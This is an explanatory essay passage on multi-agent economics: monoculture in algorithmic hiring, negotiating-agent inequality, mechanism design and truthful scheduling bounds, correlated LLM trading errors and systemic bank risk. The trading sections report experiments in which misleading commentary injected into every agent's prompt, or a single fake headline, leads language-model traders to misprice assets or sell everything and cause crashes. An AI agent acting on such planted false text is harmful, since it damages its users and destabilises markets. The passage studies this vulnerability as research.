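The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each ends up with 45.0% instead of 45.8%. A strong candidate whom the first firm overlooks gets a fresh assessment at the second if the firms use two recruiters, but if they share an algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, since in both cases a better option leaves everyone worse off.

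The loss here is less than one percentage point, and a good enough algorithm would eliminate it. If the algorithm ranked the strong candidate first with probability 0.85 and otherwise second or third with equal probability, each firm would get 46.3%. Later work also suggests that the danger to overall quality is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms respond strategically to the shared ranking instead of just following it.

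*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that sharing can even be an advantage if the firms share an average of many separate estimates. In its simulations, each estimate of a candidate's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 25 independent estimates would reduce that to 0.1. But averaging reduces only errors that differ between estimates, so it would help less with language models that tend to make the same mistakes.

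These results concern the quality of the people hired, not how applicants fare. In the three-candidate example, two people get jobs and one does not, whichever method the firms use. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm cannot change how many people go without a job, but it can affect whether the same person is rejected every time, because an algorithm that ranks someone last this month will probably do so again next month.

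### Better and worse representatives

Unequal treatment can also arise when every user has a loyal agent, because some agents are better than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees. Claude models interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled on their behalf without further instructions. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

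For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic took the sellers' higher asking prices into account.

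The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. The ratings missed the gap because each person judged their own deals, and the gap appeared only when Anthropic compared what different agents got for the same item. That problem would apply in other markets too, although the size of the gap may not carry over, since the participants were volunteers from one company trading small items.

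Other experiments find that the choice of model matters. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents negotiate for both consumers and merchants, and found large differences between models in the deals they obtained. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated bargaining in supply chains, more capable models captured more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off. Part of what a user loses by having a weak agent therefore goes to the other side, while the rest benefits no one and could be avoided if everyone had better agents.

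Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, identify two other sources of unequal results: whether people have access to an agent and how many agents they can run at once. They also point out that widely available agents could narrow existing gaps, for example by comparing prices or filling in forms for people who cannot afford expert help.

Agents can differ in how fast they learn as well as in how well they bargain. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* simulated 200 commuters, half from each of two starting points, who learned routes by trial and error. When both halves learned at the same speed on a version of Braess's network, neither had a lasting advantage. When one half learned faster, its trips stayed shorter even after learning settled. Total travel time was about the same in both cases, so it would not have revealed the inequality.

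The same study modelled Amsterdam's metro, where standard equilibrium analysis predicts that each new line makes travel fairer. The predicted gap in average travel cost between western and eastern commuters falls from 27 before the North–South line to 13.75 with it, and to 4.52 with a hypothetical further link. But if commuters on one side learned faster, the gap sometimes did not settle at the predicted level, and the slower learners continued to have longer trips.

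### When definitions of fairness conflict

A designer who measures the whole system still has to choose a definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions can conflict. For Ana and Ben, equal time did not mean equal gains. Dwork and Ilvento describe a similar conflict between individual fairness and group parity, which requires groups to have equal average chances.

In their example, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of success. Half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half has a 100% chance, so the groups have equal averages. If everyone applies twice, each person in group B has a 93.75% chance of succeeding at least once. In group A, the weaker half's chance rises to 75% and the stronger half's stays at 100%, for an average of 87.5%. The groups no longer have parity, even though the gap between any two people with different chances has shrunk.

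Parity between men and women can also hold while a smaller group loses out. Suppose the seller of household goods bids so heavily for new mothers that they rarely see job advertisements. The job advertiser sees that it reaches too few women and raises its bids for all women. It then wins more auctions for women without children but still loses those for new mothers. It may not be allowed to collect data on parenthood, in which case it cannot identify new mothers and bid more for them. Job advertisements can then reach men and women at equal rates while new mothers still rarely see them.

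A quota can make it impossible for any selection procedure to give equally able people equal chances. Suppose an employer must choose 20 people from a group of 10 and a group of 50, with the same spread of ability in both, and at least half of those chosen must come from the smaller group. Everyone in the smaller group then gets a place, while people in the larger group have an average chance of one in five. At least one person in the smaller group is therefore certain of a place while an equally able person in the larger group has a chance of at most one in five.

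## Balancing work among machines that report their own speeds

The designer who divided an assistant's time between Ana and Ben knew how much each gained from help. If the designer had to ask them, both would have a reason to exaggerate. Mechanism design is the study of how to design rules that produce the outcome the designer wants even when agents have such private information.

In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives an example in which an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. How they rank the fuels depends on whether they care more about the present (state 1) or the future (state 2). They know the state, but the authority does not.

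| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ranking | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob's ranking | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Asking for the state fails, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both. Alice would always report state 2, and Bob would always report state 1. The authority can instead have them play this game:

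| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays top | oil | coal |
| Alice plays bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, so Alice plays top and they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does, so Bob plays right and they get gas. Each state has only one Nash equilibrium, so the authority guarantees the right fuel without knowing the state.

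### A rule that King Solomon could not guarantee

Maskin found a condition, now called Maskin monotonicity, that a rule must satisfy before any mechanism can guarantee it in this way. Suppose the rule selects some outcome in one state. If that outcome does not fall below any other outcome in anyone's ranking when the state changes, the rule must still select it. The energy rule satisfies this condition. It can drop oil in state 2 because Alice then ranks oil below coal and nuclear power.

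King Solomon's rule for identifying a child's mother fails. In the biblical story, two women claim the same child, and Solomon, who wants to give it to its mother, threatens to cut it in two. The mother would rather lose the child than see it die, while the impostor would rather it die than go to the other woman.

| | A is the mother | B is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| A's ranking | A gets child, B gets child, child dies | A gets child, child dies, B gets child |
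| B's ranking | B gets child, child dies, A gets child | B gets child, A gets child, child dies |

A ranks the outcome "A gets child" first in both columns, and B ranks it higher when B is the mother. Since it doesn't fall in either ranking, monotonicity would require Solomon to give A the child even when B is the mother.

No mechanism can work, because any equilibrium that gives A the child when A is the mother is also an equilibrium when B is the mother. If both women behave the same way in the second case, A already has her favourite outcome, and B could gain only by getting the child herself. B would have wanted that as an impostor too, so if a change in her behaviour could achieve it, the women would not have been in equilibrium when A was the mother. They are therefore still in equilibrium, and the impostor gets the child. Solomon's threat worked in the story because the impostor did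 not think to copy the mother's answer.

Monotonicity is necessary but not always sufficient. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), it is sufficient when there are three or more people and nobody has a veto, meaning that the rule selects any outcome that all but one of them rank first.

Suppose Solomon can use payments, and the mother would pay up to 100 for the child and the impostor up to 60. If Solomon offers B the child for 80, B prefers that offer to A getting the child for free only if B is the mother. Because B's ranking of these two outcomes reverses depending on who she is, the rule now satisfies monotonicity. Banerjee and colleagues call a person whose ranking reverses in this way a whistle-blower.

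Solomon does not even need to know a suitable price. *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (Mihara, 2011) proposes a procedure in which each woman either claims the child or stays out. If only one claims the child, she gets it for free. If both do, each pays a small fee, say 5, and submits a sealed bid. The higher bidder gets the child and pays the lower bid. Neither woman can do better than to bid her true value, so the impostor expects to lose both the auction and the fee, and she stays out. The mother would gain at least 100 − 60 − 5 = 35 from an auction, so she claims the child and, as the only claimant, pays nothing.

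Each woman has to know whether she values the child more than the other does, and Solomon has to know that their values differ by more than the fee. The procedure also relies on neither woman planning a foolish bid. If the mother believed that the impostor would bid 1,000, she would do best to stay out, and that outcome is also a Nash equilibrium.

### Paying machines to do the least total work

In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied how a designer can assign tasks to *n* machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. Each machine may be fast at some tasks and slow at others, and only its owner knows how long each task would take. An owner's utility is the payment it receives minus the hours its machine works. The designer announces a rule for how reported times will determine the assignment and the payments. The rule is a truthful mechanism if no owner can gain by misreporting,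 whatever the others report.

If the designer only wants to minimise total hours worked, it is easy to find payments that give owners no reason to misreport. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism assigns each task to the machine with the shortest reported time and pays its owner the second-shortest time. Suppose a task takes machine A three hours and machine B five. A gets the task and a payment of 5, for a gain of 2. A's report determines whether it gets the task, but not how much it would be paid. Reporting four hours would change nothing, and reporting six would lose A the task. If B reported two hours to win the task, it would receive 3 for five hours of work.

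A's gain of 2 is also the amount by which A's presence reduces the total work, from five hours to three. VCG payments therefore give each owner a difference reward, with total work as the group's score. An owner could gain from a lie only if the lie reduced the true total, and honest reports already make that total as low as possible. (The payments do not have to balance any budget.)

An assignment with low total work can be badly balanced. Suppose there are *n* tasks and *n* machines, and one machine takes 0.99 hours per task while the others take 1 hour. VCG gives every task to the faster machine, which finishes after 0.99*n* hours. With one task per machine, everything would be done in 1 hour. For ten machines, VCG saves 0.09 hours of total work but takes almost ten times as long to finish.

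VCG always finishes within *n* times the best possible time. Its total work is no more than the total in the best-balanced schedule, which is at most *n* times that schedule's finishing time.

The same kind of payment does not work for the finishing time. Under VCG, an owner bears the cost of its own hours and the payment accounts for everyone else's, so together they make up the total hours. But if a machine is not the last to finish, its owner can bear the cost of an extra hour that does not delay the group.

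### Why truthful mechanisms cannot balance the work

A designer could fix the 0.99-hour example by reserving one task for each machine and reassigning it only if another machine reports needing less than half as long. Each machine would then keep its own task, and with suitable payments, none could gain by misreporting its speed. But if the fast machine took 0.49 hours per task, it would again get every task and finish after 0.49*n* hours, when about 1 hour is possible.

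A case with two machines and four tasks shows why every truthful mechanism runs into trouble. At first, each task takes either machine 1 hour. A well-balanced mechanism gives each machine two tasks, say tasks 1 and 2 to machine A. Now suppose A's times change while B's stay the same:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's original times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's new times | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

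A can now finish its own tasks almost immediately, so moving task 3 from B to A would get all the work done in 1.03 hours instead of 2. With the new times, A's owner will report honestly only if task 3 brings at least 1.01 in extra pay. But with that much extra pay, an owner with the original times would pretend to have the new ones, do task 3 in 1 hour, and gain at least 0.01. The mechanism therefore has to leave the assignment unchanged, and the work takes almost twice as long as necessary.

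More generally, if a machine becomes faster at the tasks it has and slower at the tasks it lacks, a truthful mechanism has to give it the same tasks as before. This follows from a condition called weak monotonicity. If *x* and *x*′ list the tasks a machine gets when it reports times *t* and *t*′, with 1 for each task it gets and 0 for the others, then

Σ (*x*ⱼ′ − *x*ⱼ)(*t*ⱼ′ − *t*ⱼ) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all tasks *j*.

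The best schedule fails Maskin's condition for the same reason. When the times change, keeping tasks 1 and 2 at the same pay does not fall in A's owner's ranking, so the rule would have to keep selecting that outcome to satisfy the condition. No mechanism could therefore guarantee the best schedule in Nash equilibrium, even if the owners knew one another's speeds. *Implementation Theory* explains that designers can still implement such rules by assuming more refined kinds of equilibrium, for example in games where agents move in turn. But *Price & Choose* (2022) cites a result by Aghion and colleagues that casts doubt on these mechanisms when agents are even slightly unsure of what the others know.

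Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the best possible. They conjectured that the true limit is *n* times the best possible, where *n* is the number of machines, which would make VCG's guarantee the best available. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2020) raised the proven lower bound from 3 times the best possible to 1 + √(*n* − 1) times, which is about 11 times for 100 machines. The same researchers proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). The limit holds even with unlimited computing power, which would be enough to find the best schedule if the designer knew the true times.

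The proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. One machine, the root, shares one such task with each of the other *n* − 1 machines, and each of those machines would take *z* hours to do its task.

1. For each shared task, find the root's threshold, the longest time it can report and still get the task. Under VCG, this would be *z*.
2. Choose a root whose thresholds add up to at least about (*n* − 1)*z*. A mechanism cannot set low thresholds for every machine. For example, if A keeps a task only when it takes less than half as long as B, then B keeps it when it takes up to twice as long as A. Thresholds of ½ and 2 average more than 1.
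3. Show that the root still gets all the shared tasks when its times are just below all the thresholds at once. This is the hardest step, because the mechanism may let one task's assignment depend on the times for another. The proof gives each pair of machines many tasks in common and shows that some choice of one task per pair works.
4. Add a task that only the root can do and that takes it *z* hours.

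The root now works for about *nz* hours. If every other machine did its own shared task instead, the machines would finish all the work in *z* hours.

### What randomness can save

A mechanism can also assign tasks partly by chance. Such a mechanism is universally truthful if it picks at random from a set of deterministic truthful mechanisms, so no owner could gain by lying even after learning which one was picked. It is truthful in expectation if lying never raises an owner's average utility, which is a weaker requirement.

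For years, the best lower bound for either kind was 2 − 1/*n*, so randomness might still have kept the ratio small for any number of machines. In September 2026, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) showed that the ratio must grow in proportion to *n* for universally truthful mechanisms that draw from a discrete distribution. Two papers in November raised the bound to (*n* + 1)/2 and extended it to every mechanism that is truthful in expectation, which includes the universally truthful ones. They were *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), whose proofs GPT-6 Astra helped with, and *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026).

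| Type of truthful mechanism | No mechanism can guarantee less than | Best guarantee known | Best guarantee for 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | *n* | *n* | 1,000 |
| Universally truthful | (*n* + 1)/2 | *n*/2 plus a smaller term | 669 |
| Truthful in expectation | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* + 5)/2 | 502.5 |
| Deterministic, with tasks that machines can split | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 | 500.5 |

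The bounds are equal when machines can split tasks, and differ by only 2 for truthfulness in expectation. Randomness therefore roughly halves the worst-case ratio in large groups and cannot reduce it further.

The number (*n* + 1)/2 is easiest to understand for a mechanism that assigns each task without regard to the others. Suppose every pair of machines shares a task that takes either of them 1 hour. The two machines' chances of getting it add up to 1, so the average chance is ½, and some machine can expect to get at least half of its *n* − 1 shared tasks. With an added 1-hour task that only this machine can do, its expected work is at least (*n* − 1)/2 + 1 = (*n* + 1)/2 hours. Removing the tasks that the other machines share among themselves doesn't change this machine's expected work, because the mechanism assigns each task separately. But all the remaining tasks could be finished in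 1 hour if each of the other machines did the task it shares with this one.

The new proofs show that linking the tasks cannot avoid this. Wang and colleagues first replace any truthful mechanism that has a finite ratio with one that does almost as well but links tasks only in limited ways. They then test this mechanism on a large set of small tasks, each included with probability ρ. The root's expected work is a polynomial in ρ of degree at most *n* − 1, however many tasks there are. With enough small tasks, the best finishing time divided by ρ drops from *n* to about 1 while ρ is still tiny. A polynomial of limited degree cannot bend that sharply without breaking other limits on the root's work, so the root stays overloaded.

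For each task, the universally truthful mechanism in the table excludes machines that take more than twice as long as the fastest one. It then chooses one of the rest at random, with probabilities proportional to 1 divided by the square of the reported time. In the 0.99-hour example with ten machines, this spreads the tasks almost evenly on average, and the last machine finishes after about 2.75 hours instead of 9.9. However, the mechanism's proven guarantee is better than VCG's only when there are at least 80 machines.

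### When the designer can check the speeds

These limits apply when only the owners know their machines' speeds and the owners will misreport them when that benefits them. A marketplace where AI agents from different companies bid for tasks could meet both conditions. A company that runs its own agents can often measure their speeds directly, in which case the limits don't apply. It still has to solve a hard scheduling problem, but *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças, 2020) notes that a fast algorithm can always get within a factor of 2 of the best finishing time.

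The theorems assume that an owner, or an agent acting for it, gives whatever report is most profitable. They therefore don't predict that AI agents will lie, and they don't cover an agent that reports its speed honestly when a lie would be more profitable. Even a slight preference for honesty may help. *Implementation with Evidence*, by Kartik and Tercieux, studies agents who can back up their reports with evidence, and replaces Maskin's condition with a looser one. In some settings, every rule meets the looser condition if agents slightly prefer to be honest.

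Measuring the work afterwards can be enough. Suppose the designer chooses the schedule that looks best from the reports, then pays each owner for the hours its machine actually worked, plus a bonus. The bonus falls by 1 for each additional hour before the last machine finishes, as calculated from the owner's measured hours and the other owners' reported times. The pay for hours worked cancels the cost of working, so the bonus is in effect a team reward, and each owner wants the group to finish as early as possible. In the four-task example, an owner with the original times who claimed the new ones would get three tasks and finish after three hours instead of two, which would cut the bonus by 1.

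### Easier versions of the problem

Truthful mechanisms can balance the work as well as possible when each machine has a single private speed and everyone knows the size of each task. Truthfulness then requires only that a machine never gets less work by reporting a higher speed, and the designer can always choose a best schedule that satisfies this. The four-task example cannot arise, because a machine cannot become faster at some tasks and slower at others.

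The guarantee is also much better when each task can take only one of two publicly known times, low or high. Lavi and Swamy found a deterministic truthful mechanism for this case whose schedule finishes within twice the best possible time, whatever the number of machines. They also proved that no such mechanism can guarantee less than 1.1 times the best possible time.

Other results do not provide a worst-case guarantee. If processing times are random, independent and similar across machines, each machine is about equally likely to be the fastest at any task, so VCG tends to spread the work out. Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou proved that, under such assumptions, VCG's ratio grows no faster than log *n*/log log *n*, which is about 5 for a million machines if we ignore the constant factor.

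A designer may also have predictions of the processing times, perhaps from earlier jobs. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan designed a deterministic truthful mechanism that uses such predictions. If the predictions are accurate, its ratio stays below a constant however many machines there are, and if they are wrong, the ratio is still at most proportional to *n*.

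## Market stability when traders make the same mistakes

The machine owners in the previous section knew their true speeds and had reasons to hide them. A market can become unstable even when every trader honestly tries to get the price right, because its stability depends on how their errors combine.

Suppose each of *N* traders estimates what a share is worth, and the market price is the average of their estimates. Each trader's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two traders have correlation ρ. This is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the average error is the sum of *N* terms of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², divided by *N*², which comes to

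(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same. If each trader's error has a standard deviation of $10, σ² is 100, and the error in the market price is as follows:

| | 10 traders | 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | variance 10, standard deviation $3.16 | variance 0.1, standard deviation $0.32 |
| ρ = 0.5 | variance 55, standard deviation $7.42 | variance 50.05, standard deviation $7.07 |

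When ρ is 0.5, adding 990 traders makes the price only about a third of a dollar more accurate, and even an unlimited number would do no better than two independent traders. Individual traders are equally accurate in both rows, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference, just as testing the three employers one at a time did not.

Rewarding each trader for accuracy can make the price less accurate. Suppose all the traders read the same news feed, whose errors have variance 1, and each does its own research, with independent errors of variance 4. A trader that gives the feed a weight of *w* and its research a weight of 1 − *w* has an error variance of *w*² + 4(1 − *w*)², which reaches its minimum of 0.8 at *w* = 0.8. If 1,000 traders all choose that weight and the price is the average of their estimates, their research errors average out but the feed's errors do not, so the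 price has an error variance of 0.64. If they all ignored the feed, each trader's error variance would rise to 4, but the price's would fall to 0.004.

A team reward based on the price's accuracy would solve this problem, because in the only equilibrium every trader gives the feed almost no weight. But the designer would have to learn the share's true value eventually, and pay competing firms for the market's accuracy instead of their own.

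### Seven models and 64 scenarios

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models' trading decisions have in common. They split each decision into a corrective part, proportional to the gap between the asset's true value and its price, and a remainder. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains. The remainder includes any response to recent price trends or market commentary.

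Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, price volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses per scenario, removed the corrective part and calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Two factors, the pair's average capability and whether the same company made both models, explained 58% of the variation in this correlation when the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. They explained 48% when the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Having the same maker had no significant effect in either case.

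A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010. By the formula above, the average correlation was just under one-half, so a large crowd of these models is equivalent to about two independent ones. Other forecasts by language models may be even more correlated. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.68.

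These correlations do not show that the models share mistakes. The remainder is what a linear response to the gap does not explain, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it can include well-reasoned reactions to other information. Two good models may agree because both respond sensibly to the analysts' views. Averaging five responses also removes some of each model's randomness, so the correlation is higher than it would be between single orders. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are not independent evidence about capability. None of the models was stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the trend may not continue among the much stronger models now available.

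### The same false story for every trader

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds to find out how agreement among traders affects prices. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some of the traders were copies of one language model, and the rest placed random orders. The price rose when traders bought more than they sold, and fell when they sold more. Tracking error was the average distance between the price and the true value.

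Replacing random traders with model traders steadily reduced the tracking error for all three models tested. In markets with only model traders, the error was about 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the lowest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. Sonnet, the most capable of the three by general benchmarks, traded most cautiously and corrected prices most slowly.

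The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every trader's prompt in every round. Mixed, generic comments did little harm. In the other condition, all eight comments claimed that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. Tracking error rose with the share of model traders, and in a market made up entirely of them it was five to seven times as high as in a market of only random traders.

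When the true value is 120 and the price is 100, a trader should buy. But a trader that relies on the misleading comments values the asset at about 90, so it sells. With the mixed comments, every order the models placed moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

A larger bonus for profits would probably have done little, because the traders' objective already favoured buying but they acted on a false belief. The same probably applies to tolls for the AI drivers who avoided the emptier road.

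The experiment shows that a unanimous false story can mislead models, but it does not show that the correlation measured in the panel causes mispricing. Ross and colleagues built the shared error into the market by giving every trader the same commentary. They did not compare groups of equally accurate traders whose errors were more or less correlated, or test whether the floor that the formula predicts remains as traders are added. They ran each combination of model, commentary and share of model traders only three times. The market had no informed people who could profit by buying when the models sold. Ross and colleagues note that real markets have such strategic responses, many related assets and changing liquidity, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

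Mixing models from different companies would remove only some of the shared error. Suppose a model's remainder has a total variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from its model family, 0.2 from conditions that affect every trader and 0.5 from the individual trader. With one family, the variance of the traders' average remainder can't fall below 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, however many traders there are. With five equally common families whose own errors are independent, that minimum is 0.3/5 + 0.2 = 0.26, and adding more families can't bring it below 0.2. In the simulated market, the largest common condition was that all traders started with the same cash and shares, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time. A designer could reduce that error by varying the starting portfolios, without changing any models.

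Wang and Saxena tested newer models and a more sudden shock. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each sold its entire position after a single fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the electronics company Emulex in 16 minutes. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions as these models, the headline caused a crash in every run. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in May 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

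None of the 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. Two controls outside the models removed both effects: an automatic order freeze that did not wait for a model's decision, and hard limits on losses. These controls restrict what the agents can do without changing their objectives or correcting their beliefs.

### Models that herd less than people

Several experiments suggest that language models could make markets calmer. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated a 2009 experiment that had tested 32 finance professionals for herding, or ignoring one's own information to follow the crowd. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders took turns, and each could see all the earlier trades and had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. After each trade, the price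 moved to reflect what that trade suggested about the asset's value.

Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models and averaged the results. In one version, following the private signal was always best, and the models did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for people. In the other, the price reacted so slowly to trades that following the crowd was sometimes profitable. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time, and people did so 51% of the time. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

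They had a shared blind spot, however. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one round, after mostly sell orders, the price had fallen to 15.52. Two agents decided they would buy even after a bad signal, because 30 is more than 15.52. But the price already reflected the earlier traders' signals. Combining it with a bad signal gives

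100 × (0.3 × 0.1552) / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 7.3,

so they should have sold. Neither agent was herding, but both made the same mistake.

Changing the colours of the signals had a larger effect. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. In a market of Claude 3.5 Sonnet traders, all of them would therefore have made the same errors without any herding. Hansen and Lee's definition of herding explicitly excludes the risks of many firms using the same model.

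Firms may also train models to herd again. The researchers told the models when following the crowd would be most profitable. In the version with slow prices, the models then followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Such herding is rational for each trader, but Hansen and Lee warn that it can still make prices more volatile.

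*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) studied bubbles in markets where traders could hold cash at 5% interest or buy an asset that paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period. The asset was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. Groups of people usually produce large bubbles in this game. The average price in 19 human markets had a mean squared error of about 430, equivalent to a typical error of about 21. In markets of 20 identical agents, the mean squared error was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for GPT-4o. The older GPT-3.5 had a mean squared error of 26.4, still far lower than in the human markets.

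These traders could calculate the correct value from their instructions, so agreement helped them. It also helped in the simulated market before Ross and colleagues added misleading commentary. Henning and colleagues also found that the agents' strategies varied less than people's. Mixing six models did not reliably make markets calmer, since one of the three mixed markets formed a bubble, though it was smaller than people typically produce.

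*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found other human-like habits in its AI traders. They expected past price movements to continue and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. They also acted on their expectations more consistently than people do, which could be a problem if many traders form the same expectations. According to the study, prompt instructions can change these habits and stabilise the market, but it leaves open whether this works when people trade alongside the models.

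### Two banks that each spread their risk

Firms can get into trouble together because they hold the same investments, as well as because they make the same errors. Economists worried about this long before language models. In *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied banks that each lower their own risk by diversifying, or spreading their money over several assets. If all the banks diversify in the same way, each is less likely to fail, but several are more likely to fail at once.

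Suppose two banks can invest in two assets, X and Y. In a bad year, each asset independently loses between 0% and 10% of its value, with every loss in that range equally likely. A bank fails if it loses more than 8%. A bank that holds only X fails with probability 0.2. One that holds equal amounts of both fails only if their average loss is above 8%, which happens with probability 0.08.

If the banks hold different assets, both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both split their money equally between X and Y, they can only fail together, which happens with probability 0.08. If X lost 9.5% and Y lost 7%, only the bank holding X would fail in the first case, but both would fail in the second.

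Now suppose that one failure costs society 1 and two failures cost 10, because no healthy bank is left to take over the lending. The table also includes a compromise in which one bank puts 75% in X and the other puts 75% in Y.

| Holdings | Each bank fails | Both fail | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 20% | 4% | 0.72 |
| 75:25 and 25:75 | 10.7% | 5.3% | 0.64 |
| Both 50:50 | 8% | 8% | 0.80 |

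Each bank is safest with a 50:50 split whatever the other does, so two banks that care only about their own survival both choose it. Of the three arrangements, this one costs society the most. Beale and colleagues recommend encouraging banks to diversify in different ways, roughly as in the middle row. In their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depended mostly on how much risk the banks took and how different their holdings were.

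The ranking depends on how much worse it is when both banks fail. If two failures cost only twice as much as one, 50:50 is best. A regulator who looked only at the banks' combined losses would see the same distribution in every row, because together the banks always hold equal amounts of X and Y. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (2020) challenges an earlier argument of this kind by the economist Wolf Wagner. It accepts that diversified banks can be more likely to default together, but finds that diversification reduces risk as measured by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small, fixed probability.

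### Charging banks for their part in a crisis

A regulator could use individual rewards to get the two banks to the middle row if each bank had its own rule, as with the two robots. But a single rule based only on a bank's own holdings could not stop both banks from choosing 75:25. They would then always fail together, with probability 0.107, and the expected cost would rise to 1.07.

A charge that depends on both banks can do better. A difference reward would charge a bank 1 if it fails alone and 9 if both fail, since its failure then raises the cost from 1 to 10. If both banks are at 50:50, each expects to pay 0.08 × 9 = 0.72. A bank that moves to 75:25 fails more often, but the two fail together only 6.7% of the time, so its expected charge falls to 0.64. The other bank then does best by moving the opposite way. If each bank picks one portfolio instead of randomizing, the only equilibria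 are the two versions of the middle row.

A failed bank cannot pay a fine, so the regulator has to collect the expected charge in advance. In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010) derive a tax that does this. In their model, a crisis occurs when the banks' total capital falls below a set fraction of their total assets, and the harm to the economy grows with the shortfall. The best tax on each bank has one part for the losses its own failure would impose on the government, which guarantees some of its debt, and another for its expected contribution to a crisis.

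To illustrate the second part, suppose that banks need capital equal to 8% of their assets and that A and B each have assets of 100. In a crisis, A has 2 of capital left and B has 9. Together they need 16 and have 11, so the shortfall is 5. A contributes 8 − 2 = 6, and B contributes 8 − 9 = −1. The regulator averages these contributions over possible crises to get each bank's systemic expected shortfall. A bank's condition at other times does not affect this figure. Pedersen (2018) illustrates this with Barings, which collapsed in 1995 when other banks were healthy, and Lehman Brothers, which collapsed during the crisis of 2008.

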